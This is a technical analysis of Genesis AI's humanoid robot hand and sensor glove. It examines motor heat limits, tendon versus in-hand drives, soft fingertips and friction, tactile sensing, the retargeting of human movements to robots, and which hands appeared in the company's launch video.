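P = (T_max − T_ambient) / R

P is the heat in watts that the motor can lose continuously, T_max is its highest safe temperature, T_ambient is the room temperature, and R is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees the motor warms per watt. RAIPAL's engineers used a limit of 80 °C and a room at 20 °C. Under those conditions, a small motor that warmed by 30 °C per watt could lose 2 watts indefinitely. If enclosing it in a finger doubled the thermal resistance, it could lose only 1 watt. The force it could sustain would then fall by about 29%, because heat grows with the square of torque.

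The joints of RAIPAL's arm had different limits, partly because the attached mechanisms carried away different amounts of heat. A finger contains little metal to carry heat away, and the neighbouring motors are warm too. The soft material over Genesis Hand 1.0 probably slows heat loss further.

The motor takes time to heat up, so a hand can briefly press much harder than it can for ten minutes. A figure for fingertip force therefore means little unless the maker says how long the hand can sustain that force.

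Software can also help limit heat. *Olaf* (2025), a paper on a robot version of an animated character, modelled each motor's heating from the square of its torque and used the predicted temperatures to train the controller, so that it would learn to keep the motors below 80 °C. A hand could similarly learn to grip no harder than necessary, although a heavy object would still need a firm grip.

### Heat and wear in tests

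Tests of hands with built-in motors show that holding still can strain them more than moving. When the MIDAS Hand's index finger lifted 1.2 kg, close to the 10 newtons in the example, its motor overheated soon afterwards. The same hand then opened and closed 5,143 times in two hours, and its hottest motor levelled off at about 49 °C. When all its fingers shared the load, the hand could lift around 9.5 kg.

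How long a robotic hand can work under load depends largely on its motors. Shaw, who developed the LEAP Hand, hung a 2 kg weight from one of its fingertips for an hour, and the motors used less than half of their maximum current. But the LEAP Hand is about 30% larger than a human hand, so it has room for stronger motors. In another of Shaw's tests, one joint of the commercial Allegro Hand repeatedly raised and lowered a 25 g toy. After 15 minutes the joint began to fail from overheating, and it eventually missed one movement in three.

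*The Open Ant* (2026) reports a similar result for small motors in a legged robot. Under a heavy load, the motors kept pushing but could not move the joints. One of the smaller motors reached its 72 °C limit and shut down after about half an hour. A larger type did better, and a heat sink kept it within its 80 °C limit, but a heat sink would be hard to fit in a finger.

Low gear ratios make long holds especially difficult. *AthenaZero* (2026) names overheating under steady loads as the main weakness of its two-armed robot with quasi-direct drive. The robot cannot hold more than 2 kg at arm's length for long. Its easily pushed joints also make the arms less stiff, so they follow a path less precisely.

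Shin and Jung avoid some of this by using only five motors, one for each finger, so each motor can be larger. In six tests, they pressed a finger against a fixed obstacle at full voltage for 60 seconds. The finger pressed with an average of 12.16 newtons and lost about 5% of its force over the minute. Without friction or other losses it would have pressed with 18.31 newtons, so about a third of the force was lost before it reached the fingertip. Their test doesn't separate the effects of heat and friction, and many jobs last much longer than a minute.

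For comparison, *RAPID Hand* (2025) reports that a hand with built-in motors can exert up to 7 newtons at the fingertip and did not overheat during repeated movements. That result is encouraging for tasks such as typing or sorting small parts, but it is little evidence that the hand could carry a full bottle across a room.

Heat is only one limit on a hand's working life. Pei cites robot installers who say some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5 kg object. Manufacturers of the leading hands promise 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, which would last one to two months at the 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a warehouse robot makes in a day. Pei warns against treating these figures as a replacement schedule, because manufacturers use different loads and definitions of failure.

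### The case for motors in the forearm

Supporters of tendon drive see these problems as a reason to move the motors from the hand to the forearm. The forearm has space for larger motors, and the fingers become slimmer and lighter. Much of the strength of a human grip also comes from muscles in the forearm. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* reports that both 1X and Tesla now put the hand motors of their humanoid robots in the forearm.

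Larger motors can also work with lower gear ratios. 1X says its hand can be pushed back at every joint and can sense contact through its cables. Forearm motors do not guarantee a low ratio, however. The Shadow Hand has them but uses a ratio of 131:1, and it instead measures cable tension with sensors.

Forearm motors can also stay cool. In *Ruka-v2* (2026), the finger motors of a cable-driven hand ran for five hours without exceeding 31 °C. They warmed by less than one degree, which suggests that the work was light, so the result cannot be compared directly with the MIDAS Hand's 49 °C.

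Engineers who prefer motors in the hand reply that cables need tensioning, wear out and are hard to model. Shaw also argues that cables often slip and deliver little force, but his own force measurements were mixed. When he pulled on bent fingers until they gave way, one cable-driven hand resisted 37.4 newtons, compared with 19.5 for the LEAP Hand and 8.5 for the Allegro, while another cable-driven hand resisted only 5.8. The quality of the design seems to matter at least as much as the type of drive.

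Easier maintenance is a stronger argument for putting the motors inside the hand. Zhu and colleagues can replace a complete finger of the MIDAS Hand in under 15 minutes by undoing a few screws and two connectors. Their hand also attaches directly to a robot's wrist, while a cable-driven one usually needs a special forearm. Pei finds that companies selling standalone hands mostly keep the motors inside for this reason.

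Modelling is becoming less of an obstacle. In one experiment Pei describes, a neural network learned to predict the forces in a finger's cables, which reduced the difference between the simulated and real finger by 41%. Other designers combine cables for strong bending with motors in the palm for spreading the fingers.

Genesis AI designs the whole robot, so it could have put the hand's motors in Eno's forearms. But the company relies heavily on simulation and wants to turn recorded human movements into robot movements with as little conversion as possible. Simulation and conversion are both easier when each motor moves one joint by a predictable amount, which may matter more to the company than a stronger grip.

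## Soft surfaces and the sense of touch

The soft surface of Genesis Hand 1.0 spreads each contact over a larger area and makes small position errors less harmful. But soft coverings wear out, complicate simulation and make it harder to know exactly where a fingertip is. A hand also needs sensors, not just a soft covering, to have a sense of touch.

### Friction and twisting

A robot that picks up an egg between two fingertips relies on friction to stop the egg from sliding down. The grip holds as long as, at each fingertip:

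F_sideways ≤ μ × F_pressing

F_sideways is the force along the surface of the shell, F_pressing is the force into it, and μ is the coefficient of friction, which depends on the two materials.

A 60 g egg weighs about 0.59 newtons, so each of two fingertips carries about 0.29 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.3, as it might be for smooth plastic on eggshell, each fingertip has to press with at least 0.98 newtons. A rubbery surface with a coefficient of 1 needs only 0.29 newtons. Accelerating the egg upward at 3 m/s², for example, raises the required force by about 30%.

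The formula does not include the size of the contact, which affects the pressure on the shell. If a soft covering widens the contact from a radius of 0.5 mm to 5 mm, the area grows 100-fold and the average pressure falls to a hundredth, so the shell is less likely to crack.

A larger contact also resists twisting better, because the egg can turn only by dragging its shell across the whole contact patch, and friction has more leverage further from the centre. In a round patch of radius r under even pressure, the average distance from the centre is two-thirds of r, so the largest torque that the patch can resist is:

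T_max ≈ 0.67 × r × μ × F_pressing

*Simultaneous Contact-Rich Grasping and Locomotion via Distributed Optimization* (2022), on climbing robots, uses this factor, while *Robust Planning for Multi-stage Forceful Manipulation* (2022) uses 0.6. Both combine sliding and twisting in a single condition:

(F_sideways / μF_pressing)² + (T / T_max)² ≤ 1

Here T is the torque that the object exerts on the patch. A fingertip that uses more of its friction to carry weight therefore has less left to resist twisting. Suppose two fingertips press with 1 newton each, the coefficient of friction is 0.5 and each patch has a radius of 5 mm. Even with the lower factor of 0.6, they could hold the egg about 4 mm to one side of its centre of gravity without it turning.

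Softness can also weaken a grip. Jang, Petrichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Soft finger rotational stability for precision grasps*, studied air-powered fingers that bend along their whole length. These fingers exert limited force, especially in precision grasps, where the contact area is small. A held object can also rotate until it slips out. A soft layer over a firm finger should reduce these problems because the finger underneath keeps its shape.

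### How softness absorbs errors

With a soft fingertip, a small position error causes only a small force error. Suppose the pinch force rises by 1 newton for every millimetre the fingers close, and the robot aims for 1.5 newtons. If backlash puts the fingertip up to 0.8 mm off, the actual force will be between 0.7 and 2.3 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, holding the egg takes at least 0.59 newtons, so it doesn't slip.

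A firmer fingertip leaves much less room for error. *A Mixed-Stiffness Anthropomimetic Fingertip Broadens the Operating Range for Coin Grasping* (Go, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives stiffness figures for artificial fingertips with two kinds of silicone skin, one about 17 times as stiff as the other. At 17 times the stiffness, the same 0.8 mm error would either raise the pinch force to about 15 newtons or leave a gap between finger and egg.

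Back-drivable joints also absorb errors, but a push must first move the motor's rotor, while the skin gives immediately. Softness also helps when an object sticks and then suddenly slides. *A Dexterous and Compliant Gripper With Soft Hydraulic Actuation for Microgravity Manipulation* (2026), which describes a gripper for a free-flying space robot, explains that a yielding contact makes the resulting changes in force less abrupt.

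This is also why Genesis AI wants the hand's surface to behave like skin. Its technical post lists "soft-contact dynamics" among the features a robotic hand should share with a human hand. When a person pinches an egg, the skin flattens, so the positions of the finger bones partly determine the force. A robot that copied those positions with hard fingertips would press with a different force, so it could no longer learn from the demonstration how to hold an egg.

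The argument works only if the covering resembles skin closely enough. Genesis AI has not published its hardness, thickness or coefficient of friction.

### Soft and rigid fingers compared

Lin, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, compared a partly soft hand with the rigid LEAP Hand, which they built with the same motors. Their own hand has rigid finger segments and rubbery joints. The researchers fixed the robot's arm in a good position, and ten people used each hand by remote control, with 150 seconds for each attempt:

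| Object | Success with the partly soft hand | Success with the rigid hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wine glass | 100% | 100% |
| Egg | 90% | 40% |
| Raspberry | 100% | 60% |
| Corn chip | 100% | 60% |

The rigid hand often crushed the raspberry and the chip. When it tried to lift the egg, the egg usually slipped or time ran out. Both hands lifted the wine glass every time, but people took more than twice as long with the rigid hand because they were afraid of breaking the glass.

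These results favour softness but are weak evidence for Genesis AI's covering. The softer hand was soft mainly in its joints, the LEAP Hand is bulkier, and the participants knew how the two hands differed. With only ten attempts per object, chance could also explain part of the gap.

Go and colleagues tested different fingertips on a machine that tried to pick up a 500-yen coin lying flat on a plate by pressing two fingertips against its edge and rotating one. They tried 36 combinations of finger positions, ten times each. Soft fingertips with no nail never lifted the coin. Fingertips with uniformly soft skin and a rigid nail lifted it in 51% of attempts, and the rate rose to 65% when the sides of the pad were firmer than the centre, as they are in a human finger.

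The nail stopped the soft pad from deforming further, so the pad could hold the coin's edge. The nail did not go under the coin. The firmer sides helped in the same way, although the uniform pad did better when the researchers moved the coin along the length of the finger. A covering that only imitates the softness of skin may therefore lack part of what makes a fingertip work. Genesis AI does not mention fingernails in its description of the hand.

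The best surface also depends on the object. *The Quadruped Soft Tail* (2026) compared soft and rigid grippers for a robot that takes contamination samples. The rigid gripper picked up a thin wipe in fewer than half its attempts and was 65% less successful than a soft gripper with the same number of fingers. But it was better than every soft gripper at picking up a gasket, a flat sealing ring.

### The costs of a soft surface

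Soft parts wear out. Lin and colleagues note that rubbery joints eventually break when they bend repeatedly at one point, so their design uses joints that roll and spread the load. Durability also varies a lot between materials. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes an abrasion test that barely affected the gel on one touch sensor but destroyed two others. Shaw, however, credits the combination of rigid and soft parts in the second LEAP Hand with making it stronger and more durable. Genesis AI has not said how long its covering lasts or whether an owner can replace it.

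Soft surfaces are also harder to simulate. Software needs to track only the position and orientation of a rigid object, but a soft one can deform at every point. Lin and colleagues modelled their soft joints as ordinary hinges because simulated soft materials do not reliably behave like real ones.

In *Tactile Genesis* (2026), Chung, Yamazaki and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Genesis AI simulated a gel pad with markers inside it and compared the markers' movements with those in a real pad. After they had tuned the simulation to match, the error was still about 33% when an object pressed into the gel and 17% when the object dragged across it. Two earlier simulators did worse on both tests. These errors matter to Genesis AI because it relies on simulation to test its model.

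The third drawback is uncertainty about position. A robot calculates where its fingertips are from its joint angles, which do not change when the skin compresses. If a pipette presses 1 mm into the skin, the joint sensors do not detect the movement, yet 1 mm is all the error that a task with millimetre precision allows. Fingers with soft joints have a similar problem. Lin and colleagues report that their hand repeated its movements as consistently as the rigid one, with errors below 0.01 radians, but they measured this at the motors, so the figure excludes some of the bending in the joints. Touch sensors can correct such errors, and so can cameras with a clear view.

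### How tactile sensors work

A *pressure array* is a grid of small sensing points, called taxels. In a resistive array, the most common type, pressing on a taxel changes its electrical resistance. In a capacitive array, pressing on a taxel pushes two conductive layers closer together, which changes how much charge they store. Pei describes resistive arrays as cheap, fast and the usual choice for mass production. Most of them measure only how hard something presses, not the sideways force that comes before a slip, and their readings can drift.

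A *magnetic sensor* has small magnets in a soft layer above chips that measure magnetic fields. When something pushes on the layer, the magnets move and the field changes. The direction of the change shows whether the push is straight down or sideways.

A *camera-based gel sensor* uses a camera inside the fingertip to film the back of a soft membrane. Software works out the object's shape and the forces on it from how the membrane deforms. These sensors show the finest detail, but the camera takes up space, so most designs fit only on flat pads or fingertips. The hand in *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (2025) is an exception, as it can sense details of 0.1 mm over 70% of its surface.

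Touch sensors vary widely in price. *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested a $35 resistive array with 384 taxels, a $35 magnetic sensor, a $965 camera-based sensor and a $27 contact microphone. The microphone picks up the vibrations of a slip or an impact but cannot locate their source.

Many sensors sit under a soft layer that affects their signal. *Modular Anthropomorphic Hand Design via Multi-Parameter Finger Benchmarking and Selection* (2026) warns that a skin that is too soft may absorb differences in force before they reach the sensor. A soft skin that protects fragile objects, such as eggs, can therefore also make them harder to feel.

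### What touch adds

Because most tactile sensors have soft or rubbery surfaces, a robot may improve after its owner fits them even if it ignores their readings. Zorin and colleagues separated the two effects. For each of six sensors, they recorded people steering a robot gripper to pick up and move a can that was either empty or full of marbles. They then trained one controller with the touch data and another without it, leaving the sensor on the gripper in both cases. Each controller made 20 attempts:

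| Sensor on the gripper | Successes without touch data | Successes with touch data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single pressure sensor | 10 | 10 |
| Pressure array | 14 | 17 |
| Liquid-metal pressure sensor | 10 | 15 |
| Contact microphone | 13 | 18 |
| Magnetic | 17 | 18 |
| Camera-based gel | 19 | 16 |

On average, touch data raised the number of successes from about 14 to 16. The differences between the surfaces were larger. Without touch data, the gripper succeeded 10 times with one sensor attached and 19 times with another. Grip explains only part of this, because the researchers class the liquid-metal sensor as high-friction, yet it did no better than the single pressure sensor. The comparison between surfaces is rough, since each sensor had its own recordings and a second laboratory tested the microphone.

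A gripper needs little touch information to move a can. Chung and colleagues studied harder tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand, the XHand1: turning an object on the palm, moving an object into a target position with the fingers, and spinning a screwdriver. They first trained a "teacher" program that received the object's exact position. Then they trained "student" programs to copy the teacher using only the hand's joint angles and one type of touch data.

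Students with no touch data did worst on all three tasks. For turning an object on the palm, the location of the sensors mattered more than their type. Students with sensors only on the fingertips did much worse than those that also had them on the palm and the lower parts of the fingers. About 200 taxels across the whole hand were enough. Measuring force and torque at each taxel gave the best results overall, especially when the object was likely to slip from the fingers. Simulated gel sensors were less useful because pressing at one point also moves nearby markers, which makes the local force harder to read.

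These findings are useful to hand designers, but they come almost entirely from simulation, and the students had no cameras. The one test on a real XHand1 used its fingertip sensors, which are the only ones it has. The hand achieved one or two successes, as the simulation had predicted for that arrangement. Nobody has yet confirmed on a real hand the advantage of covering the whole hand with sensors.

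Other research also suggests that a hand can work with fairly few sensors. Pei cites a study that reduced the touch sensors on a Shadow Hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of the performance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a real Allegro Hand that rotated objects without cameras, using 16 sensors that registered only contact or no contact. Another controller rotated objects without vision or touch, so some simple tasks don't require touch.

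Touch is more valuable when the important information is invisible. *DexSkin* (2025) describes a flexible skin for a gripper's fingers. In one task, the robot had to put an elastic band around a box, but some bands were perforated and would snap. The controller with data from the whole skin could detect from the tension which bands to replace. Only this controller could recover when something disturbed the robot.

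Despite such results, few robots use touch in this way. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* covers 113 papers on methods, of which 63 use the word "tactile". Only eight involved a robot that had a real touch sensor on its hand and used the readings while working. Some researchers leave touch out because it is difficult to simulate. Others have trouble with the sensors. In an interview published by ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, engineers who fitted touch sensors to a Shadow Hand warned that sensors that do well in the laboratory can fall short on wear, repeatability and ease of installation. Cost does not explain the limited use of touch well, since one camera-based sensor costs about $15 to make in batches of a thousand.

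### Sensing in Genesis AI's hands

In its technical post of May 2026, Genesis AI describes dense tactile sensing across the glove that records its training data. The company's press release calls this an "electronic skin". The post lists no sensors for Genesis Hand 1.0, but it says the glove's interface can be shared with the hand. This could mean that the hand has the same skin or only that both can produce data in the same format.

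The post also does not make clear whether GENE-26.5 uses touch when it controls a robot. The model can take in tactile data, but the post mentions such data only for the glove and lists only "controls" for the robot recordings. The post also says the model can infer missing types of data, so it could probably run on a hand without touch sensors.

Information about Eno is more specific but second-hand. Humanoid Guide's *Genesis AI unveils Eno, a headless humanoid with dexterous hands* summarises a June 2026 report by Forbes, which had seen the robot in San Carlos. According to the summary, each of Eno's hands has tactile sensors and an onboard camera. The camera is probably for looking at objects up close, which would help when the arms block other views, though it could conceivably be part of a gel sensor. Genesis AI mentions neither the tactile sensors nor the camera in its announcement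 of Eno.

The type, number and location of Eno's tactile sensors have not been published. If they are only on the fingertips, the hand cannot reproduce all the signals the glove records, and results from Chung and colleagues suggest it would have particular difficulty turning objects on its palm.

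## Transferring human hand movements through a matching glove

Genesis AI expects recordings from its sensor glove to control its human-sized hand with little conversion. Most robotic hands differ in shape from a human hand, so software has to convert human movements into commands for them, a step called *retargeting*. Retargeting usually loses some of the movement, because the robot's fingers may be too long, lack a joint or bend around different axes.

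### How ordinary retargeting works

Retargeting starts with a recording of the person's hand. Cameras can film it, but the fingers are often hidden behind each other or the object, whereas a glove measures the fingers' movements directly. Both methods give the joint angles, or the positions of points such as knuckles and fingertips, at each moment of the movement.

An engineer then has to choose which aspects of the human movement the robot should preserve. The simplest choice is to copy the joint angles. MANUS, which makes motion-capture gloves, says this is fast but can lose accuracy when the human and robot hands differ.

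When the joints of the finger used earlier to calculate fingertip positions are bent by 30, 40 and 20 degrees, its tip is 81 mm from the base knuckle. If every segment of the robot's finger is 10% longer, the same angles put its tip 10% further away in the same direction. The robot's fingertip then misses the person's fingertip position by about 8 mm, whereas a pipetting task needs precision of about 1 mm.

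The other choice is to copy the fingertip's position and let the joint angles change. The longer finger can reach the same point at the same tip angle if its joints bend by about 19, 69 and 2 degrees, but its middle joint is then about 10 mm from where the person's was. This offset hardly matters in a pinch, where only the fingertips touch the object, but when the whole finger wraps around a handle, it could leave a gap or make the finger hit the handle.

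Next, software has to find the joint angles. A simple version looks for the angles that make this total as small as possible:

Σ ‖p_i(q) − h_i‖² + λ ‖q − q_previous‖²

Here q is the list of the robot's joint angles, p_i(q) is the resulting position of its fingertip i, and h_i is the position of the person's fingertip i. The second term discourages sudden jumps from the previous angles, and λ controls how strongly. Engineers can add other terms, for example to keep the thumb the right distance from each finger, but improving one term can worsen another. *Analyzing Key Objectives in Human-to-Robot Retargeting for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which compares such terms on real robots, calls it impossible to reproduce human movements completely on a mechanically different hand.

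A neural network can do this step instead. *HumDex* (2026) describes a small network that converts the positions of a person's five fingertips into 20 joint angles for the Wuji Hand. It typically needs about 20,000 frames of training data, which take less than 20 minutes to record. The five positions contain only 15 coordinates, too few to fully determine 20 joint angles, so the network has to fill in the rest from its training examples. The Wuji Hand has as many driven joints as Genesis Hand 1.0, so that number of joints does not by itself make conversion unnecessary.

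The last step is to correct the contacts. An error of 3 mm may not matter while a finger moves through the air, but it can leave the finger hovering above a bottle cap or, in a simulation, sinking into it. *TopoRetarget* (2026) says that many retargeting methods account for only the hand. Its own method also preserves the hand's position relative to the object. *DexLink* (2026), a paper about software and not the DexLink Hand, describes a method that compares the distances between points on the hand and the nearest parts of the object's surface. Such corrections require the object's shape and position, which a glove does not measure.

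### The one-to-one-to-one mapping

Genesis AI wants to skip most of these steps. Its press release describes a "1:1:1 mapping" between the glove, the wearer's hand and the robotic hand. If the glove measures a bend of 30 degrees at the base knuckle of the index finger, the robot can bend the same knuckle by 30 degrees:

q_robot = q_person

When the human and robot fingers have the same segment lengths and joint axes, copying the joint angles puts every part of the robot finger in the right place relative to the palm, so the transfer preserves both the angles and the fingertip position. If the soft covering also behaves like skin, the robot finger should touch the object in much the same way as the human finger.

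Even with a perfect copy of the human hand, some of the recorded movement has to be converted. The robot has to calculate which arm movements will bring its palm to where the person's was, and its arm may have different proportions. The transfer could also lose the cupping of the wearer's palm, since Genesis Hand 1.0 probably has a rigid palm.

Genesis AI writes in its technical post that the hand eliminates the need for "complex retargeting algorithms", which leaves room for simple ones.

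### What the glove records

The glove tracks the fingers electromagnetically. In such systems, a transmitter usually creates a magnetic field, small sensors on the hand measure it, and software calculates the sensors' positions from the readings. The method works even when an object hides the fingers. MANUS, which also uses it in its gloves, advertises it as free of drift, meaning errors do not build up over time. Metal can distort magnetic fields, which could be a problem in factories. Genesis AI has not published its glove's accuracy.

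The glove's touch sensors can record how hard each part of the hand presses on an object, which cameras cannot measure directly. TechRadar's *A robot hand wiping some egg off its fingers with a towel* describes the glove as thin and wireless, with a camera. The company's trainers wear a second camera on their heads and perform a task, such as cracking an egg, hundreds of times. The cameras can capture some information about the object that the other sensors miss.

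Genesis AI and its staff have described the cost in several ways:

| Source | Claim about the glove |
| --- | --- |
| Press release, May 2026 | Hardware 100 times cheaper than "typical options" |
| Vivian Sun, a Genesis AI vice president, to TechRadar | 50 times cheaper than the next product in the industry |
| Sun, in the same interview | 100 times cheaper than teleoperation |

Sun did not give TechRadar a price for the glove, but Popa (2026), in *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race*, puts it at $300. At that price, Sun's comparisons imply about $15,000 for the nearest product and $30,000 for teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot directly, often to record training data. The $30,000 figure is plausible for equipment that includes a robot, but the company has not said which products it used for either comparison.

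In Genesis AI's internal tests, collecting data with the glove was up to five times as efficient as traditional teleoperation, and the company says the data was also better. If efficiency means demonstrations per hour, one day with the glove could replace up to five days of teleoperation. A large gain is plausible because people work faster when they can feel what they are holding. *ART-Glove* (2026), a paper on another touch-sensing glove, attributes the difficulty of handling objects by teleoperation to limited touch feedback and the mismatch between the operator's hand and the robot's.

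But an hour of glove data may be less useful than an hour of teleoperation, because a teleoperated robot has already carried out the movements in its recordings, whereas a glove records movements that the robot may be unable to copy. The glove's larger advantage may be that workers can wear it on the job, including for tasks that Genesis AI could not recreate in its own building. Sun gave TechRadar the example of jet engine repair.

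The 200,000 hours of data behind GENE-26.5 equal about 100 people working full-time for a year. Genesis AI does not say how many of those hours came from the glove and how many from video. The one-to-one-to-one mapping applies only to the glove recordings. For the video, software has to estimate hand movements from images of people whose hands were never measured.

### How much gets lost

Genesis AI's technical post describes the transfer from human demonstrations to the hand as "near-lossless". The term comes from computing, where lossless compression shrinks a file so that the original can be restored exactly. The company could support the claim by playing glove recordings back on the hand and publishing the differences in position and force, but it has not done so. Information could be lost in several ways.

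One is that people's hands differ in size. Humanoid Guide's *DAS Dex* lists a competing glove for palms 150 to 200 mm long, probably meaning the whole hand. Suppose a robotic hand is 175 mm long and has the index finger from the example, and that finger length is proportional to hand length. For people at either end of the range, copying the joint angles would put the robot's fingertip about 12 mm from theirs.

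A difference in size between the wearer's hand and the robot's would affect some grips more than others. If the robotic hand is 10% larger in every dimension, its thumb and finger still meet when the wearer's do. But when the wearer holds a 40 mm jar lid, the robot's fingertips would be 44 mm apart and would not touch the same lid. A hand 10% too small would close toward 36 mm and squeeze the lid too hard. Genesis AI could choose wearers whose hands match the robot's or adjust each recording to the wearer's size, but the adjustment would be a form of retargeting.

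Motors also respond differently from muscles. A robot lags behind its commands, and the lag varies with its speed, its load and whatever it is touching. A model trained on teleoperation data learns to compensate for this lag because the data includes it. Since recordings of human movement don't include the lag, Genesis AI tried to reduce it by replacing the control software supplied with its robot's arms.

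When an arm traced a circle 15 cm across in four seconds, the new software cut the average error from about 20 mm to about 2 mm. In a separate test of one joint, it cut the delay from about 80 milliseconds to 9. At the speed of the circle test, an arm moves about 9 mm during the longer delay and 1 mm during the shorter one. Genesis AI has not published the same measurements for the fingers.

A robot finger sent to exactly the right position can still press with the wrong force. Suppose a person presses on an egg until the fingertip skin flattens by 1.5 mm. If the skin pushes back with 1 newton per millimetre, the force is 1.5 newtons. A robot with identical skin is then commanded to move its finger to the recorded position, but its joint also gives way, by 1 mm at the fingertip for every newton. The skin and the joint each take up half of the 1.5 mm, so the finger presses with only 0.75 newtons.

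The glove's pressure readings could help the robot correct this, but only if the robot can measure its own grip. The glove also affects the contact, because the wearer feels and holds the object through it. *From Wearable Interfaces to Dexterous Policies* (2026) notes that such recording hardware becomes part of the physical interaction. For example, if the outside of the glove is more slippery than the robot's covering, the wearer will grip harder than the robot needs to.

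Genesis AI's training method suggests that the transfer is incomplete. After training GENE-26.5 on human data, the company adds a small amount of data from the robot. Most of the difficult skills in the launch video required less than an hour of robot data, or fewer than 200 attempts for skills lasting under 20 seconds. The company also tested the model on new tasks with 20 to 30 minutes of data each.

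These are small amounts for such difficult skills. Part of this data probably teaches the model the details of a new task, so the amount doesn't only measure what was lost in transferring movements from the human hand to the robotic one. The figures also come from the earlier hands, which the company says were less like human ones, so Genesis Hand 1.0 might need less data.

### Experiments with human data

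In the experiment closest to Genesis AI's idea, a person and a robot wore the same glove. *OSMO* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two American universities, describes a glove with 12 sensors on its fingertips and palm, each measuring pressure and sideways force. Because the robot wore the glove too, the touch readings and the appearance of the hand were similar in the human recordings and on the robot.

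A controller trained only on human demonstrations succeeded in 72% of attempts to wipe a surface. It did better than controllers that relied on cameras alone, which sometimes failed because of poor contact with the surface. This shows that a robot can learn a task involving touch without any robot data. However, wiping mainly requires steady pressure, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work for tasks such as screwing on a small cap, where the fingers have to move separately.

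Matching the sensors does not always remove the need for robot data. *TacOT* (2026) added five force sensors to a motion-capture glove and used a robotic hand that also measures force at its fingertips. The researchers recorded human and robot demonstrations separately, without pairing them, and their software used the touch data to help find corresponding moments in the two sets. Genesis AI also trains on unpaired human and robot recordings.

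Other researchers have accepted the mismatch between human and robot hands and used more data. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) tests how much this helps by training five versions of a model with between zero and 7,831 hours of video from cameras worn by people. Retargeting software had converted the hand movements for the robot. All five versions had the same amount of robot data and number of training steps. Each then attempted four tasks on a real robot, 20 times per task.

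Success rates rose with every increase in human data. If the extra data had made no difference, the chance of the five versions ranking in this order would have been about 1 in 120. This is good evidence that a model can learn from imperfectly converted movements, which weakens the argument that a robot needs an exact copy of the human hand.

*HumanScale* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares models trained first on human video with models trained first on robot data. Retargeting gave the human video only approximate movement labels, but the models that started with it did better in unfamiliar conditions and kept improving with more data after the others had levelled off.

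Datasets in this research are also growing fast. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that pretraining on human video brings steady gains for robotic hands with many joints. According to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), EgoScale used more than 20,000 hours, and each doubling of the data reduced the model's prediction error by roughly the same amount. Dyna-2 used a million hours, five times as many as Genesis AI had in May. *Open-HumanWAM* itself finds that variety helps as well as quantity, which supports Genesis AI's plan to record people in many workplaces.

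Differences between human and robot bodies still matter, even with large amounts of human data. EgoScale's developers added a stage of training with matching human and robot data before using their model on robots. *EgoStudy* (2026) notes that differences in movement can limit transfer even when the hand tracking is accurate. Shaw used human videos to teach robotic hands but built a motion-capture teleoperation system to collect better demonstrations for harder tasks.

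These experiments vary the data, whereas Genesis AI's main claim is about the hand. A direct test of that claim would be to train the same model on the same glove recordings for two hands, one closely matched to a person's and one not, and compare how much robot data each needed. Genesis AI could run this test because it has both Genesis Hand 1.0 and the earlier hands.

### Other matching hands and gloves

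At least two other start-ups have built matching hands and gloves, although Genesis AI's press release describes its combination of a hand and a data system as the first of its kind. Proception, a California company, makes the ProHand, a cable-driven hand with 22 degrees of freedom. Its ProGlove has the same sensor skin as the hand, and the wearer can add a headset to record what they see. In a launch post on *Proception Inc*, a page run by its investor Y Combinator, the company argues that teleoperation is limited by the number of robots available and misses the small adjustments people make when they feel an object.

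Proception, which raised $11 million in its seed round, has announced its first deliveries to researchers and robotics companies, so people outside the company can check how well the hand and glove match. The cables may make an exact match harder, because any stretch in them would add error to the angles copied from the glove.

Origami Robotics has a design closer to Genesis AI's, with motors in the joints and a glove developed alongside the hand. On Y Combinator's *Origami Robotics*, the company first says that pairing the hand and glove "eliminates" the embodiment gap, but later says only that it has "minimized" the gap. The weaker claim is probably right, for the same reasons as with Genesis AI. Origami has sold hands to Amazon and offers customers thousands of hours of recordings.

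Some researchers avoid retargeting by having a person operate the robot's own hand. In *RealDexUMI* (2026), the operator wears a robotic hand and controls it with a glove on the palm side. The robotic fingers touch the object, and researchers later attach the same hand and its camera to a robot. *DEX-PHD* (2026) describes a similar device that people hold instead of wearing. *DexTac* (2026) also avoids retargeting, using direct teaching by hand.

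These methods record movements that the robotic hand has made, so differences in finger length do not matter. But people have to work through a machine, and a cook or mechanic could hardly do a normal day's work that way. This is a disadvantage for Genesis AI, which wants to collect much of its data from people doing their normal jobs.

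## What the filmed tasks show about precision and coordination

The tasks in Genesis AI's launch video require accurate positioning, careful control of force, and coordination between fingers and hands. The robot completed all of them on film, but it was not using Genesis Hand 1.0, and it failed at some steps nearly half the time.

### Whose hands appear in the video

Genesis AI states in its technical post that GENE-26.5 was still running on earlier equipment at launch and that the filmed tasks all used one hardware platform. If both statements are accurate, the footage of these tasks does not show the new hand. The company had also bought at least some of the equipment, since it compares its own control software with that of "the arm supplier".

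The press release, by contrast, could easily lead readers to think that the new hand performed the tasks, though it never says so. Genesis AI announces a "proprietary" robotic hand and then credits the tasks to "Genesis AI's robotic system". TechRadar's reporter wrote that Genesis AI had built and programmed the hands in the videos. Vivian Sun, the company's vice president, told the reporter that "these hands are made proprietary to Genesis AI", but she may have been talking about the new hand rather than the hands in the videos.

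Roboticists identified the filmed hand as the commercial Wuji Hand, and one of them criticised Genesis AI's wording as ambiguous. In July 2026 the roboticist Chris Paxton identified the hands in a Genesis AI wiring task as Wuji hands. Genesis AI does not name the maker of the filmed hands in its technical post, press release or June announcement of Eno.

It is therefore well established that the filmed hand was not Genesis Hand 1.0. It was probably a Wuji Hand, but this is an inference. Both hands have 20 driven joints, so the joint count cannot distinguish them, and in the egg video the robot wears latex gloves that hide much of the mechanism.

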